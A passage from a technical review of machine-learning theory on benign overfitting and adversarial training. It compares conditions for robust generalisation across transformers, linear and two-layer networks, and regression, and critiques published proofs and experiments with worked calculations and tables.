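| Work | Network | Success if | Failure if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Convolutional, max(0, z)^q with q > 2 | n·SNR^q = Ω̃(1) | n⁻¹·SNR^(−q) = Ω̃(1) |
| Kou and colleagues | Convolutional, ReLU | n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d | n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d |
| Jiang and colleagues | Transformer | n·SNR² = Ω(1) | n⁻¹·SNR⁻² = Ω(1) |

All three are scaling conditions, not strict phase transitions. Kou and colleagues bound the share of mistakes, while the other two bound the test loss. A loss above a constant does not by itself prove that the network makes many mistakes.

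The conditions scale differently with the SNR. At an SNR of 0.1, n·SNR² reaches 1 with 100 examples, while n·SNR³ needs 1,000 examples to reach 1. Jiang and colleagues count this difference as an advantage of transformers over the network of Cao and colleagues when the SNR is below 1.

The constant can be far from 1. In the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, the boundary between low and high test loss lay near n·SNR² = 1,000. This is partly because they define SNR using the noise level of most patches, σ = 0.2, although one noise patch per input had a level of 4. Using σ = 4 instead puts the same boundary at 2.5. Zhang and colleagues extend this kind of analysis to adversarially trained transformers and prove that n·SNR² = Ω(1) is sufficient for low robust error, provided that the attack is weak enough and some technical assumptions hold.

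### Adversarial training of linear classifiers

Under an ℓ2 attack on robustly separable data, a linear classifier converges to the same max-margin direction whatever the attack budget, so attacking the training examples does not force it to drop memorised noise.

Overfitting can nevertheless be benign under attack. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove this for inputs x = yμ + ξ, where the noise coordinates are independent and sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. A share of up to β of the labels may be wrong, and the errors may depend on the input. The main assumptions are:

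- The dimension d is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n.
- β is below a small constant.
- The budget ε is below a constant and does not exceed the margin of the training data, so a robust fit exists.
- ‖μ‖² is at least a large constant times both log n and ε‖μ‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm.

The algorithm is gradient descent on an exponential loss, and it attacks every example exactly at each step. As the number of steps grows, the bound for ℓp attacks with p between 1 and 2 becomes

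robust error ≤ β + exp( −C₁·[ (‖μ‖² − 4ε‖μ‖*) / ((C₂ + ε)√d) − ε ]² )

Here C₁ and C₂ are new constants. For p above 2, the last ε becomes ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), because the same budget allows perturbations of greater ℓ2 length. With p = 4 and d = 10,000, the added factor is ten.

If n is fixed and ‖μ‖ grows as d^r, with r above 1/4 and at most 1/2, the bound approaches β for p up to 2. As d grows, a fixed ε shrinks relative to ‖μ‖. The argument also holds only if the quantity in square brackets is positive, which requires ε to be at most of the order of ‖μ‖²/√d. Because the noise here has constant size, ε/‖μ‖ can be at most of the order of the SNR.

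By the linear calculation, the averaging classifier resists relative budgets up to about √(n·SNR²) when n·SNR² is small. This is √n times the budget in the theorem, whose bound does not improve with more examples. The assumption on d also keeps n·SNR² below a small constant. The theorem therefore establishes success only for weak attacks on very high-dimensional data, and it provides neither a matching result for failure nor a sample-size threshold.

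The experiments used 50 training examples, 2,000 test inputs and 10% wrong labels, and averaged ten runs. In every setting, the classifiers fitted all the training examples. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1 or an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, and ‖μ‖ set to d^0.3 or d^0.4, robust error fell steadily towards 10% as d grew. When ‖μ‖ was d^0.2, below the d^(1/4) the theory requires, robust error first fell and then rose.

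In further runs with d = 200 and ‖μ‖ = 200^0.3 ≈ 4.9, larger budgets generally led to higher robust error. These runs lie outside the theorem's assumptions because n‖μ‖² is about 1,200, six times d. Two-layer ReLU networks behaved much like the linear classifiers. In the published version, Chen and colleagues add experiments in which overfitting becomes harmful once the data violate one of the assumptions.

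### Adversarial training of two-layer networks

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and Arora, 2024) extends the result to networks with one hidden layer. Training adjusts only the first layer. Half of the second-layer weights are fixed at +1 and half at −1, up to scale. The theorem covers non-smooth activations such as ReLU, as well as smooth versions of leaky ReLU, a ReLU variant with a small slope below zero.

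The data again have the form x = yμ + ξ, with independent sub-Gaussian noise coordinates, and the fraction β of wrong labels is below a small constant. The noise must also be strongly log-concave, which means roughly that its density falls off from its peak at least as fast as a Gaussian's. The dimension must be at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n²(log n + ε²). The starting weights and the learning rate must be very small.

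Under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of up to ‖μ‖, adversarial training then brings the robust training loss to zero, even though some labels are wrong. The clean test error ends up close to β, but the robust test error does so only if the budget is small enough. Experiments on synthetic and real data support the theory.

The training result holds for a wide range of budgets, including some at which a robust fit to the training set is little evidence of robust generalisation. In a Gaussian mixture, which the theorem covers, no classifier has a robust error below 50% at a budget of ‖μ‖, yet the network still fits its training set under that attack. In the earlier linear example with n = 20, training examples withstand perturbations of up to 24.5, which is more than twice ‖μ‖. Most of this margin comes from memorised noise.

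The algorithm allows perturbation budgets up to ‖μ‖ because it leaves the examples unperturbed at the first step. The network initially outputs zero for every input, so no perturbation can raise the loss at that step. The first step then points the weights in a useful direction. If the algorithm perturbed the examples at that step too, the budget would have to stay below a fixed fraction of ‖μ‖.

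Wang and colleagues call the earlier linear result questionable because Chen and colleagues do not show that their classifier has a small robust training error. This objection is weaker in the limit of infinite training, because if the attack budget is strictly below the margin, the weights converge in direction to a classifier that gets every training example right under attack. But the guaranteed convergence is extremely slow. After t steps, the bound on the remaining misalignment scales as log n/log t, which is still 0.57 for n = 50 and t = 1,000.

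### Regression: accurate on clean inputs, vulnerable under attack

In linear regression, benign overfitting can destroy robustness. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) studies targets of the form y = ⟨θ, x⟩ + noise, where θ has finite length, the noise has variance v, and there are more coefficients than examples. The learner uses the minimum-norm solution, which is the shortest coefficient vector θ̂ that fits every training target exactly. Earlier work established when this solution is benign, meaning that its excess squared error on new clean inputs tends to zero. Roughly, the inputs need a few high-variance directions and very many low-variance ones, called the tail.

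Under these conditions, Hao and Zhang prove that for any ℓ2 attack budget above zero, the adversarial squared error divided by the squared budget tends to infinity as n grows. A perturbation of length ε changes the value of the true function ⟨θ, x⟩ by at most ε‖θ‖, so the true function does not have this weakness.

The mechanism resembles memorisation in the patch model. Let S be the sum of the variances in the tail, so that the tail part of an input has a squared length of about S. To fit an error eᵢ in the i-th target, the minimum-norm solution adds roughly eᵢ/S times the tail part of xᵢ to the coefficients. This addition has a squared length of about eᵢ²/S. The tail parts of different inputs are nearly orthogonal, so the n additions together give

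‖θ̂‖² ≥ constant × nv/S

A new clean input hardly overlaps with the stored tail parts, so its prediction stays accurate. But an attacker can perturb the input along θ̂, which changes the prediction by ε‖θ̂‖.

The result depends on label noise. The theorem requires v to be much larger than S/n, which makes nv/S grow without limit. Without noise, the minimum-norm solution is a projection of the true θ onto the span of the training inputs, so its norm is no larger than that of θ and it is just as robust. Even with noise, nv/S can grow very slowly. In one of the paper's examples, v = 1/log n and S is about n^(3/4), so nv/S is about n^(1/4)/log n, which is only 5.4 at n = 10⁸ and 36 at n = 10¹².

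A ridge penalty shortens the coefficient vector θ̂. Hao and Zhang regard ridge regression as a variant of adversarial training in this setting. Under further conditions on θ and the variances, they prove that no choice of penalty gives both a bounded adversarial error and a clean error that shrinks as fast as without the penalty. With a penalty that keeps the adversarial error bounded, the clean error can still tend to zero, but more slowly. The trade-off can disappear if the variances or the coefficients fall off quickly, because a model can then ignore the tail. A parallel result shows the same vulnerability in very wide two-layer networks whose weights stay close to their starting values.

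### Why the two kinds of result differ

Adversarial training does not explain the difference, at least for linear models under ℓ2 attacks. It leads to the same max-margin direction as ordinary training, so an ordinary classifier trained to convergence in the setting of Chen and colleagues would be just as robust.

Hao and Zhang reconcile the results by saying that label noise is low in the classification theorem. This explains part of the difference, but β can stay constant in that theorem as d grows. In classification, fitting a wrong label takes about as much memorised noise as fitting a right one, so wrong labels weaken the signal by a constant factor and hardly lengthen the memorised part. In regression, the errors in the targets account for all the growth in nv/S.

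The two settings differ more in how strong the attack is relative to the signal. In the mixture, when n·SNR² is small, the attack can change the averaging classifier's score by a fraction of about εσ√(d/n)/‖μ‖² of the signal. This fraction tends to zero if ε and n are fixed and ‖μ‖ grows faster than d^(1/4). In the regression theorem, the true function's coefficients θ have finite length, so the attack's effect on the prediction outgrows them.

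The directions that store the noise also differ in variance. Each noise coordinate in the mixture has a variance of constant order, while the tail directions in regression can have variances close to zero, so a perturbation of fixed length can be far larger than the natural variation in those directions. The two theorems also use different measures of error. A classifier makes a mistake only if the sign changes, whereas squared error depends on every change in the prediction and has no upper limit.

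### Robust memorisation

In the results so far, overfitting is either harmless under weak attacks or disastrous under any attack. Adversarial training on photographs tends to fall between these two cases. The CIFAR-10 networks that resist attacks on their training images but fail on about half of attacked test images still classify more than 80% of clean test images correctly. Li and Li (2023), in *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, explain this combination with a model in which each input contains a signal patch among noise patches.

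They describe three stages in the adversarial training of a two-layer convolutional network on such data. The network first learns part of the signal, enough to classify clean inputs. But the attack keeps the training loss high, and the network begins to learn the noise patches of individual examples. In the last stage, it memorises this noise strongly enough to classify the training examples correctly even under attack. New inputs contain the signal but not the memorised noise, so clean error is low and robust error is high.

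The linear example at n = 20 has the same outcome, but without separate stages. For any attack budget between 4.1 and 24.5, typical training examples withstand the attack and typical new inputs do not, while clean error stays at about four in a million. With 500 examples, the range shrinks to 9.1–11.0, and most of that lies above ‖μ‖ = 10, where the attacker can erase the signal anyway. A larger n·SNR² therefore closes most of the gap between robust training accuracy and robust test accuracy.

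Deep networks can also fit the training set under attack and still generalise robustly. In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) construct infinitely many deep ReLU networks that fit the attacked training set almost perfectly and have low robust error. The construction requires good-quality data, a small ℓ∞ budget, and classes separated by at least twice that budget. If the target function is smooth enough, the number of parameters need only be proportional to n.

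CIFAR-10 appears to meet the separation requirement, since its classes start to overlap only at perturbation budgets far above the usual one. The proof constructs its networks explicitly instead of training them by gradient descent, so it shows that good robust fits exist but not that training finds one.

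## When adversarial training or more data lowers robust accuracy

Under an ℓ2 attack on robustly separable data, adversarial training does not change the direction of a linear classifier, so it has no effect on robust accuracy. Against other attacks, it can lower robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) compares adversarial and ordinary training on the same data and against the same test-time attack. Adversarial training can give higher robust error than ordinary training when there are few examples. In the paper's image experiments, it gives lower robust error once there are enough examples.

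The harm arises from directed attacks, which use their perturbation budget on the features that identify the class. Examples include a sticker on a traffic sign and a shadow over a bird. The object stays recognisable, but the image contains less information about it. In an ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack, the trained model's weights determine the perturbation, and these weights may have little to do with the true signal.

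### Why training on weakened signals backfires

The proof uses a linear model. The first coordinate of each input is y·r/2, with no noise, so r is the distance between the classes. The other d − 1 coordinates are Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2. A classifier that uses only this coordinate can therefore classify every attacked input correctly, so the lowest possible robust error is zero.

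Training finds the max-margin classifier. An attack with budget ε_train shortens the signal in every training example from r/2 to r/2 − ε_train, so adversarial training amounts to ordinary training on data with a weaker signal. The resulting weights satisfy

signal weight : noise weight = (r/2 − ε_train) : γ

Here γ is the largest margin a classifier could achieve on the training examples using only their noise. When n is well below d, γ is about σ√(d/n − 1). This margin is large because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, so one direction can fit them all. The attack does not perturb the noise coordinates, so γ is unchanged. Adversarial training therefore moves weight from the signal to memorised noise.

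With a test budget of ε_test, the robust error is

Φ( −(r/2 − ε_train)(r/2 − ε_test) / (σγ) )

Clarysse and colleagues prove that for n < d − 1 this error strictly increases with ε_train. Each unit of signal weight adds r/2 to the score, and the attacker can remove at most ε_test of that. Because r/2 is greater than ε_test, reducing the signal weight always lowers the score by more than it limits the attacker.

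They describe the effect using clean error and the share of inputs whose prediction the attacker can change, here called susceptibility. These are the same two terms as in the inequality of Zhai and colleagues. One of their simulations uses d = 1,000, n = 50, r = 6, σ = 1 and a test budget of 2.5. For these values, the formula predicts that raising the training budget from 0 to 2.5 lowers susceptibility from 37% to 21% but raises clean error from 2% to 37%, so robust error rises from 37% to 48%. At smaller training budgets, even susceptibility rises slightly, to 40% at a budget of 1.

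The next table, also a calculation, shows the dependence on n for d = 10,000, r = 12, σ = 1 and a budget of 4 in both training and testing:

| n | Robust error, ordinary training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 39% |
| 200 | 4% | 28% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.003% | 9% |
| 5,000 | below 10⁻⁹ | 0.005% |

The difference is greatest at about 170 examples. With fewer, it narrows because ordinary training also learns the signal poorly. The paper's simulations show the same narrowing at very small n.

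Adversarial training never overtakes ordinary training in this model. Once n exceeds about 2(d − 1), no linear classifier can separate the examples using the noise alone. Any weight on the noise then lowers the margin, so both methods put all the weight on the signal and reach zero robust error. The linear model explains why adversarial training does harm at small n, but the advantage of adversarial training at large n must come from something the model leaves out.

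A corollary extends the theorem to small ℓ1 attacks, where the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. The strongest ℓ1 attack on a linear classifier changes only the coordinate with the largest weight, which here is the signal.

### Experiments on birds, hand gestures and CIFAR-10

The Waterbirds task is to tell water birds from land birds in images made by pasting photographed birds onto random backgrounds. Clarysse and colleagues trained a ResNet50 image network, pretrained on ImageNet, on this task and tested two attacks. The first brightened or darkened the bird by up to 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Against it, adversarial training raised robust error when n was below about 200 and lowered it when n was larger. The second attack added motion blur to the bird. Against this one, adversarial training raised robust error slightly at n = 20 but lowered it at n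 = 50. The sample size at which adversarial training starts to help therefore depends on the attack, even with the same images and network.

Even with early stopping at the point of lowest robust error on held-out images, adversarial training could still produce higher robust error than ordinary training. With 20 training images and the lighting attack, robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training.

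On CIFAR-10, the attacker placed a black square of 2 by 2 pixels anywhere in the image. At test time the researchers tried every position, so these robust errors are exact for this attack. With 500 training images, 50 from each class, adversarial training did worse on all four networks in their comparison:

| Network | Clean error, ordinary / adversarial | Susceptibility, ordinary / adversarial | Robust error, ordinary / adversarial |
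|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 44% / 52% | 50% / 40% | 64% / 66% |
| ResNet50 | 45% / 53% | 47% / 45% | 62% / 68% |
| VGG11 | 40% / 48% | 43% / 34% | 55% / 63% |
| VGG16 | 41% / 50% | 48% / 42% | 60% / 65% |

Clean error rose by eight or nine points on every network, which outweighed the fall in susceptibility. On larger subsets of CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 did better with adversarial training than without it.

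The harm also grew with the strength of the training attack. During training, the algorithm tested only the few mask positions where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels. At n = 500, testing more positions raised clean error by more than it reduced susceptibility. A weaker attack worked better here, contrary to the usual advice to train against the strongest one available.

The CIFAR-10 comparison does not isolate the effect of attacking the training images, because the researchers tuned each method separately for low robust error and the ordinary networks ended up with 100 to 300 times as much weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also drew only one random subset per sample size, so repeated runs do not show how much the result depends on the choice of images. The two-point difference for ResNet34 is weak evidence by itself, although it has the same direction in all four networks.

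The hand-gesture experiment is closest to the theory because it uses a linear classifier. It had 300 near-infrared training images of two hand poses, each cropped to 200 by 200 pixels, and 200 test images of other people. Robust error rose with the size of the black square used in training. Pictures of the weights show that the classifier relied more on the background after training with squares of 10 or 25 pixels, which explains the increase.

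### Three attack regimes under a linear loss

These experiments vary the training method at a fixed n. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, instead study how increasing n affects models trained with the same adversarial method. They measure loss on clean inputs, so their results do not directly concern robust error.

Their main theorem covers the Gaussian mixture under an ℓ∞ attack, with independent noise in each coordinate. The loss is linear, −y⟨w, x⟩, and every weight must lie between −W and W. Let μⱼ ≥ 0 be the signal in coordinate j. The theorem states that there are constants 0 < δ₁ < δ₂ < 1 such that:

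- **Weak attack:** if ε is below δ₁ times the smallest μⱼ, the expected clean loss falls at every n.
- **Medium attack:** if ε is above δ₂ times the largest μⱼ but below the smallest, and all coordinates have the same ratio of signal to noise, the loss falls, rises and falls again.
- **Strong attack:** if ε is at least the largest μⱼ, the loss rises with every additional example beyond some n.

The medium regime shows a form of double descent as the number of training examples grows. The stage in which adding data hurts generalisation becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the signal strength.

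The proof contains an error, however, which a single coordinate is enough to expose. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. Adversarial training chooses the weight w that maximises

wu − ε|w|, subject to |w| ≤ W

The best weight is W with the sign of u if |u| exceeds ε, and 0 if |u| is smaller than ε, because every non-zero weight then makes the objective negative. In the second case, the formula in the proof instead gives a weight of size W with the wrong sign. With u = 0.5, ε = 0.9 and W = 1, it gives w = −1 and an objective of −1.4, whereas w = 0 gives an objective of 0.

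The following values of the expected clean loss use μ = 1, σ = 2 and W = 1. The parameters match a simulation in the paper, and the values are calculated from the two formulas:

| ε | Weights | n = 2 | n = 16 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | as published | −0.47 | −0.73 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | corrected | −0.49 | −0.84 | −0.99 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | as published | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.38 | −0.68 |
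| 0.9 | corrected | −0.44 | −0.58 | −0.69 | −0.84 |
| 1.2 | as published | −0.25 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | corrected | −0.38 | −0.34 | −0.16 | −0.02 |

With the corrected weights, the double descent disappears. The loss keeps falling as n grows, as long as ε is no larger than μ. For a stronger attack, the loss in this example falls until about n = 4 and then rises towards zero. More data can therefore still raise the clean loss, but only when the attacker can erase the signal, in which case no classifier has a robust error below 50%. In the published version of the paper, Min and colleagues say they include this strong regime mainly for completeness, since attacks in practice seldom exceed the signal.

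Even this rise depends on the linear loss, which keeps falling as a correct score grows. With one coordinate, every positive weight gives the same predictions and a clean error of 31%. The loss at ε = 1.2 rises because a growing share of training sets give a weight of zero, which makes no prediction. A zero weight is reasonable against an attacker who can reverse the signal. If the attacker also acts at test time with the same budget, the expected linear loss of the corrected solution falls as n grows, for every ε.

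### Checks with other losses

Min and colleagues also run checks that do not depend on the faulty formula. The most relevant one counts misclassifications on a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture with μ = σ = 1, using a classifier that assigns inputs above a cut-off to class +1. For ε up to 0.5, clean error fell with n after the first three examples. For ε between 0.7 and 1.0, it rose and then fell, and when ε exceeded the signal, it rose with n. The simulation therefore supports the claim that more data can increase clean error over some range of n even when the attack is weaker than the signal, although the proof for the linear loss does not.

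They also prove how clean error depends on ε and the number of training examples, n, in what they call the Manhattan model. At each of N positions along a line there are two possible inputs, one from each class, at heights μ and −μ. The classifier is a step function that separates high inputs from low ones, and its height stays at zero wherever training gives no reason to change it. If ε is below 2μ, clean error is zero for every n. If ε is between 2μ and 1/2, clean error rises with every additional example.

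This happens because an example at a new position forces the step function's boundary far enough away to withstand the attack, which takes it past the other class's input at the same position. The classifier therefore gets one of the two inputs wrong at every position in the training set. A training set of n examples covers, on average, a share 1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ of the N positions, and clean error is half that share. With N = 100, clean error is 32% after 100 examples and 48% after 300.

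More data lower robust error, which is the objective of adversarial training, but raise clean error. At a position outside the training set, the attacker can make the classifier wrong on both inputs, but at a position in the training set, the attacker can do so on only one of them. Robust error therefore falls from 100% towards 50% as the training set grows, and robust and clean error always add up to 100%.

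The remaining checks use losses that depend on the size of the score or the prediction. For a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a penalty on its weights, clean loss fell as n grew when ε was small, but rose when ε was large. With a signal of 1 in each of two coordinates, the change came between ε = 0.5 and ε = 0.7. The loss is max(0, 1 − score), so it can rise because the weights shrink, even if the classifier makes no more mistakes.

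In one-dimensional regression, more data began to hurt at a perturbation budget between 0.6 and 0.8 for standard normal inputs, and between 4 and 7 for inputs that were one plus a Poisson variable with mean 5. Min and colleagues suggest that the threshold is higher for the Poisson inputs because their distinct values are at least 1 apart. A simpler explanation is that these inputs average 6, so the same budget is a smaller fraction of their size.

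### The gap between robust and standard models

The faulty weight formula comes from a companion paper by Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*. It studies the clean loss of an adversarially trained model minus that of an ordinary one, with the same data model and linear loss. If every coordinate has signal μ and noise σ, and ε is below μ, this gap grows while

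n < max{ 3/2, 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) } · (σ/μ)²

and shrinks once

n ≥ ( K₀ + 2 log(1/(1 − ε/μ)) ) · (σ/μ)²

where K₀ is a constant that does not depend on the data. A single critical n lies between the two bounds. If ε exceeds μ, the gap grows at every n and approaches a positive limit.

These conclusions still hold after the correction. When |u| < ε, the published formula gives a distance of 2W between the two models' weights, but the true distance is W. The correction therefore halves the gap at every n, and also its limit, but does not change the critical n. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the peak is at about 14 examples for ε = 0.5, 24 for ε = 0.9 and 42 for ε = 0.99. The number of examples at the peak grows without bound as ε approaches μ, but only logarithmically.

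With the corrected weights and ε below μ, both models improve at every n, even while the gap between them grows. The gap widens at first because the ordinary model learns the sign of each coordinate's signal from few examples, while the robust model also requires the estimated signal to exceed ε. Later the ordinary model can improve little further, and the robust model catches up.

Chen, Min and colleagues prove a similar result for binary inputs like those of the Bernoulli model, except that the gap oscillates around a curve that rises and then falls. In regression simulations with normal inputs, the gap widened all the way to n = 20, even at ε = 0.05. It was minus infinity at n = 1 because least squares with one example can divide by an input close to zero, which makes its expected error infinite. Adversarial training prevents this by keeping the coefficient small.

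### A cost in clean accuracy that vanishes with data

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which the best predictor is also fully robust, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict when data are unlimited. Most inputs are whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to either side of one. The target is the nearest whole number plus noise, so the true function is a staircase. The attacker can move an input only within its own step.

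With few examples, ordinary training fits a smooth line through the whole numbers. This line is nearly right for most inputs and extends well to steps with no training examples. Adversarial training has to make the function flat around each training input, so it fits a staircase over the steps with training examples and extends badly to the others. In simulations, the adversarially trained model therefore had the larger clean error at small n. The gap shrank as n grew, and eventually the adversarially trained model had the smaller error, because the true function is also flat around those inputs and enforcing this helps with the rare inputs between whole numbers.

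Adversarial training raised clean error because the robust function is more complicated than the one that suffices for most clean inputs. Poor optimisation cannot explain the increase, since the loss is convex. When the true function was constant, adversarial training had lower clean error than standard training at every sample size, because it averaged out some of the noise in the targets.

In the staircase problem, the adversarially trained model lost some clean accuracy but had the lower *robust* error at every sample size. Self-training with 1,000 unlabelled inputs removed most of the loss in clean accuracy. With few examples and a directed attack, by contrast, adversarial training lowers both clean and robust accuracy.

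On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues trained on between 1,250 and 50,000 images with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. The gap in clean error between standard and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. They predict that enough data would close the gap, which goes beyond what they measured. They also report that with only about 100 images, the adversarially trained model was sometimes slightly better on clean inputs. A gap that starts near zero, widens and then narrows would match the critical n of Chen, Min and colleagues, but one remark about very inaccurate models is weak evidence for that pattern.

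On MNIST, as with the constant function, adversarial training lowered clean error. The test used a small convolutional network, and the benefit was largest at small n. Min and colleagues cite earlier MNIST results as a realistic case of more data hurting clean accuracy, but Raghunathan and colleagues trace the loss in one of those results to a poor choice of starting weights, from which adversarial training had not converged.

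### Why one threshold is not enough

The sample size needed for robust generalisation depends on the training method as well as on the data and the attack. In the directed-attack example with d = 10,000, ordinary training brings robust error down to 10% at about 113 examples, and adversarial training does so at about 930. The order notation of earlier sections can express this. Adversarial training shortens the signal by the factor 1 − ε/‖μ‖, where ‖μ‖ = r/2, so the quantity that governs its success is

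n·SNR²·(1 − ε/‖μ‖)²

With ε = 4 and ‖μ‖ = 6, the last factor is 1/9, which accounts for most of the eightfold difference. A boundary measured for adversarially trained models is therefore not a lower limit on the data needed for robustness.

The sample size at which adversarial training starts to outperform ordinary training is a separate threshold, and it may be far from the first. The linear model has no such threshold, because ordinary training is better until both methods are perfect. On Waterbirds, the threshold fell from about 200 images to fewer than 50 when the attack changed from lighting to blur. In the staircase problem, adversarial training gives lower robust error at every n, but lower clean error only at large n.

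None of these works proves that the robust error of a fixed training method rises with n. In the directed-attack model, robust error falls with n under both methods, and in the Manhattan model it falls while clean error rises. The proved reversals are in clean error, or in which of two methods is better at a given n. A plot of robust error against n for adversarial training can therefore show a single clear transition without showing that ordinary training would have done better over a range of sample sizes.

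## Measuring the boundary over sample size and signal-to-noise ratio

To find the boundary where adversarially trained models start to generalise, researchers train a separate model for each combination of sample size (n) and signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and map how well each one resists attacks on new inputs. Zhang and colleagues report the most extensive maps. These show where accuracy changes, but further tests are needed to show that the boundary follows n·SNR² or that the change is sharp.

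### From a grid of models to a contour

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a grid of values for n and SNR, and generate a training set for each cell.
2. Run adversarial training in every cell until the training loss reaches the same target L₀, so that low test accuracy reflects poor generalisation and not unfinished training.
3. Attack a fresh test set and record the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly.
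4. Colour each cell by this robust accuracy, which gives a heatmap.
5. Choose a cut-off, such as 80%, and recolour the cells above and below it in two colours. The line between the colours is the contour.
6. Compare the contour with the predicted curve.

If the boundary lies at n·SNR² = c for some constant c, taking logarithms gives

log SNR = ½ log c − ½ log n

With log n on the horizontal axis and log SNR on the vertical axis, this is a straight line with slope −1/2. The constant c sets only the height of the line, and a scaling condition leaves c unspecified, so the slope is what an experiment can check. Results for other networks, all for ordinary training, imply different slopes. The last column below shows how far the SNR at the boundary should fall as n rises from 2 to 22, the range in the synthetic experiment of Zhang and colleagues:

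| Quantity that stays constant along the boundary | Source | Slope | Fall in SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| n·SNR² | Jiang and colleagues | −1/2 | 3.3-fold |
| n·SNR³ | Cao and colleagues, q = 3 | −1/3 | 2.2-fold |
| n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), with d and σ fixed | Kou and colleagues | −1/4 | 1.8-fold |

These slopes are hard to tell apart over such a short range of n. If an experiment locates the boundary SNR to within about 20% at each end of the range, the slope between those two points has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to separate −1/2 from −1/3.

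A contour that only slopes downwards is weak evidence, because almost any learning method improves with more data and less noise. A two-colour map also shows a sharp edge even when accuracy changes gradually.

The cut-off can change the slope too. The formula for the averaging classifier under an ℓ2 attack shows this for a Gaussian mixture with d = 1,024 and n between 2 and 22:

| ε/‖μ‖ | Slope of the 50% contour | Slope of the 90% contour |
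|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.37 |

Whether a classifier reaches 50% robust accuracy depends only on its alignment with the signal, which depends on n·SNR². To reach 90%, it must also overcome the random noise in each test input. When the attack is weak, that noise matters more than the attack, and the 90% contour follows the rule for clean accuracy, in which n·d·SNR⁴ is constant. A measured slope of −1/4 could therefore mean that the attack was too weak to affect the slope, so it would not refute the n·SNR² rule for robustness.

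### The synthetic grid

Zhang and colleagues generated patch-model data with d = 1,024, 16 patches per input and a noise variance of 0.4 per coordinate. They varied the sample size n from 2 to 22 and the SNR from 0.16 to 16. For each combination, they trained a small transformer with one attention layer using full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 until the loss fell below 0.01. The attack was PGD with 20 steps of size 0.2ε and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.05‖μ‖ per patch. They measured clean and robust accuracy on 100 test inputs.

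Over this grid, n·SNR² runs from 0.05 to about 5,600, so a boundary near 1 would be visible. Both heatmaps show a high-accuracy region and a low-accuracy region, and Zhang and colleagues describe the boundary between them as having the form n·SNR² = Ω(1). They report no fitted slope and no estimate of the constant. They also describe the condition as necessary, but they prove only that it is sufficient, so the low-accuracy region is their only evidence of necessity.

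The training curves suggest that the constant is far above 1. With SNR fixed at 12, the models fitted the training data at every plotted n, but robust accuracy improved only when n was large. At that SNR, n·SNR² is already 288 with two training examples. The boundary value of n·SNR² would then be in the hundreds or higher, which the order notation allows.

Training may also fail at the smallest n because all the examples come from one class. The data model draws each label by a fair coin toss, so two training examples belong to the same class half the time, and four do so one time in eight. A model cannot learn the second class's signal from such a sample, however strong the signal is. Unless Zhang and colleagues balanced the classes, the result at n = 2 depends heavily on which labels were drawn, and a single run cannot separate this effect from that of memorised noise. They do not report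 repeated runs.

Test sampling adds further uncertainty. With only 100 test inputs per cell, the standard error at 50% accuracy is 5 percentage points, so neighbouring cells can easily appear in the wrong order. This can shift the exact path of the contour, but it doesn't affect the large regions of high and low accuracy. Synthetic test inputs are very easy to generate, and using 10,000 per cell would cut the standard error to half a point.

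The grid also lies far outside the conditions of the theorem. One condition requires d to be at least on the order of n²·d_h/L₀², where d_h = 128 is the width of the attention layer's internal vectors. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 5 million at n = 2 and 600 million at n = 22, while the experiment uses d = 1,024. The experiment therefore tests whether the scaling extends beyond the conditions of the proof, but it does not check the theorem itself.

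In any cell with robust accuracy well above 50%, the network must give extra attention to the signal patch, unless the attack failed to find the damaging perturbations. If attention were uniform, the network would average the 16 patches and apply one weight vector v. Because the two classes' signals are orthogonal, the signal patch could then contribute at most 0.71‖μ‖·‖v‖/16, or 0.044‖μ‖·‖v‖, to the scores of both classes at once. An attacker who moves every patch by 0.05‖μ‖ can lower the score by 0.05‖μ‖·‖v‖, so robust accuracy would stay below 50% at every n and SNR.

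### Images with added noise

Photographs have no known SNR, so Zhang and colleagues set one by scaling each image to an ℓ2 length of 5 and adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. The variance of the noise determines the SNR. On MNIST, an SNR of 0.4 corresponds to a noise standard deviation of 0.45 per pixel, about 2.5 times the typical pixel value of the scaled image.

The network had two attention layers with four heads each, followed by a ReLU layer. The researchers ran a first MNIST grid with PGD, and then used the stronger APGD attack on three datasets, the third being Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes:

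| Data | n | SNR | n·SNR² | ε/‖μ‖ | Accuracy cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000–6,000 | 0.4–2 | 160–24,000 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
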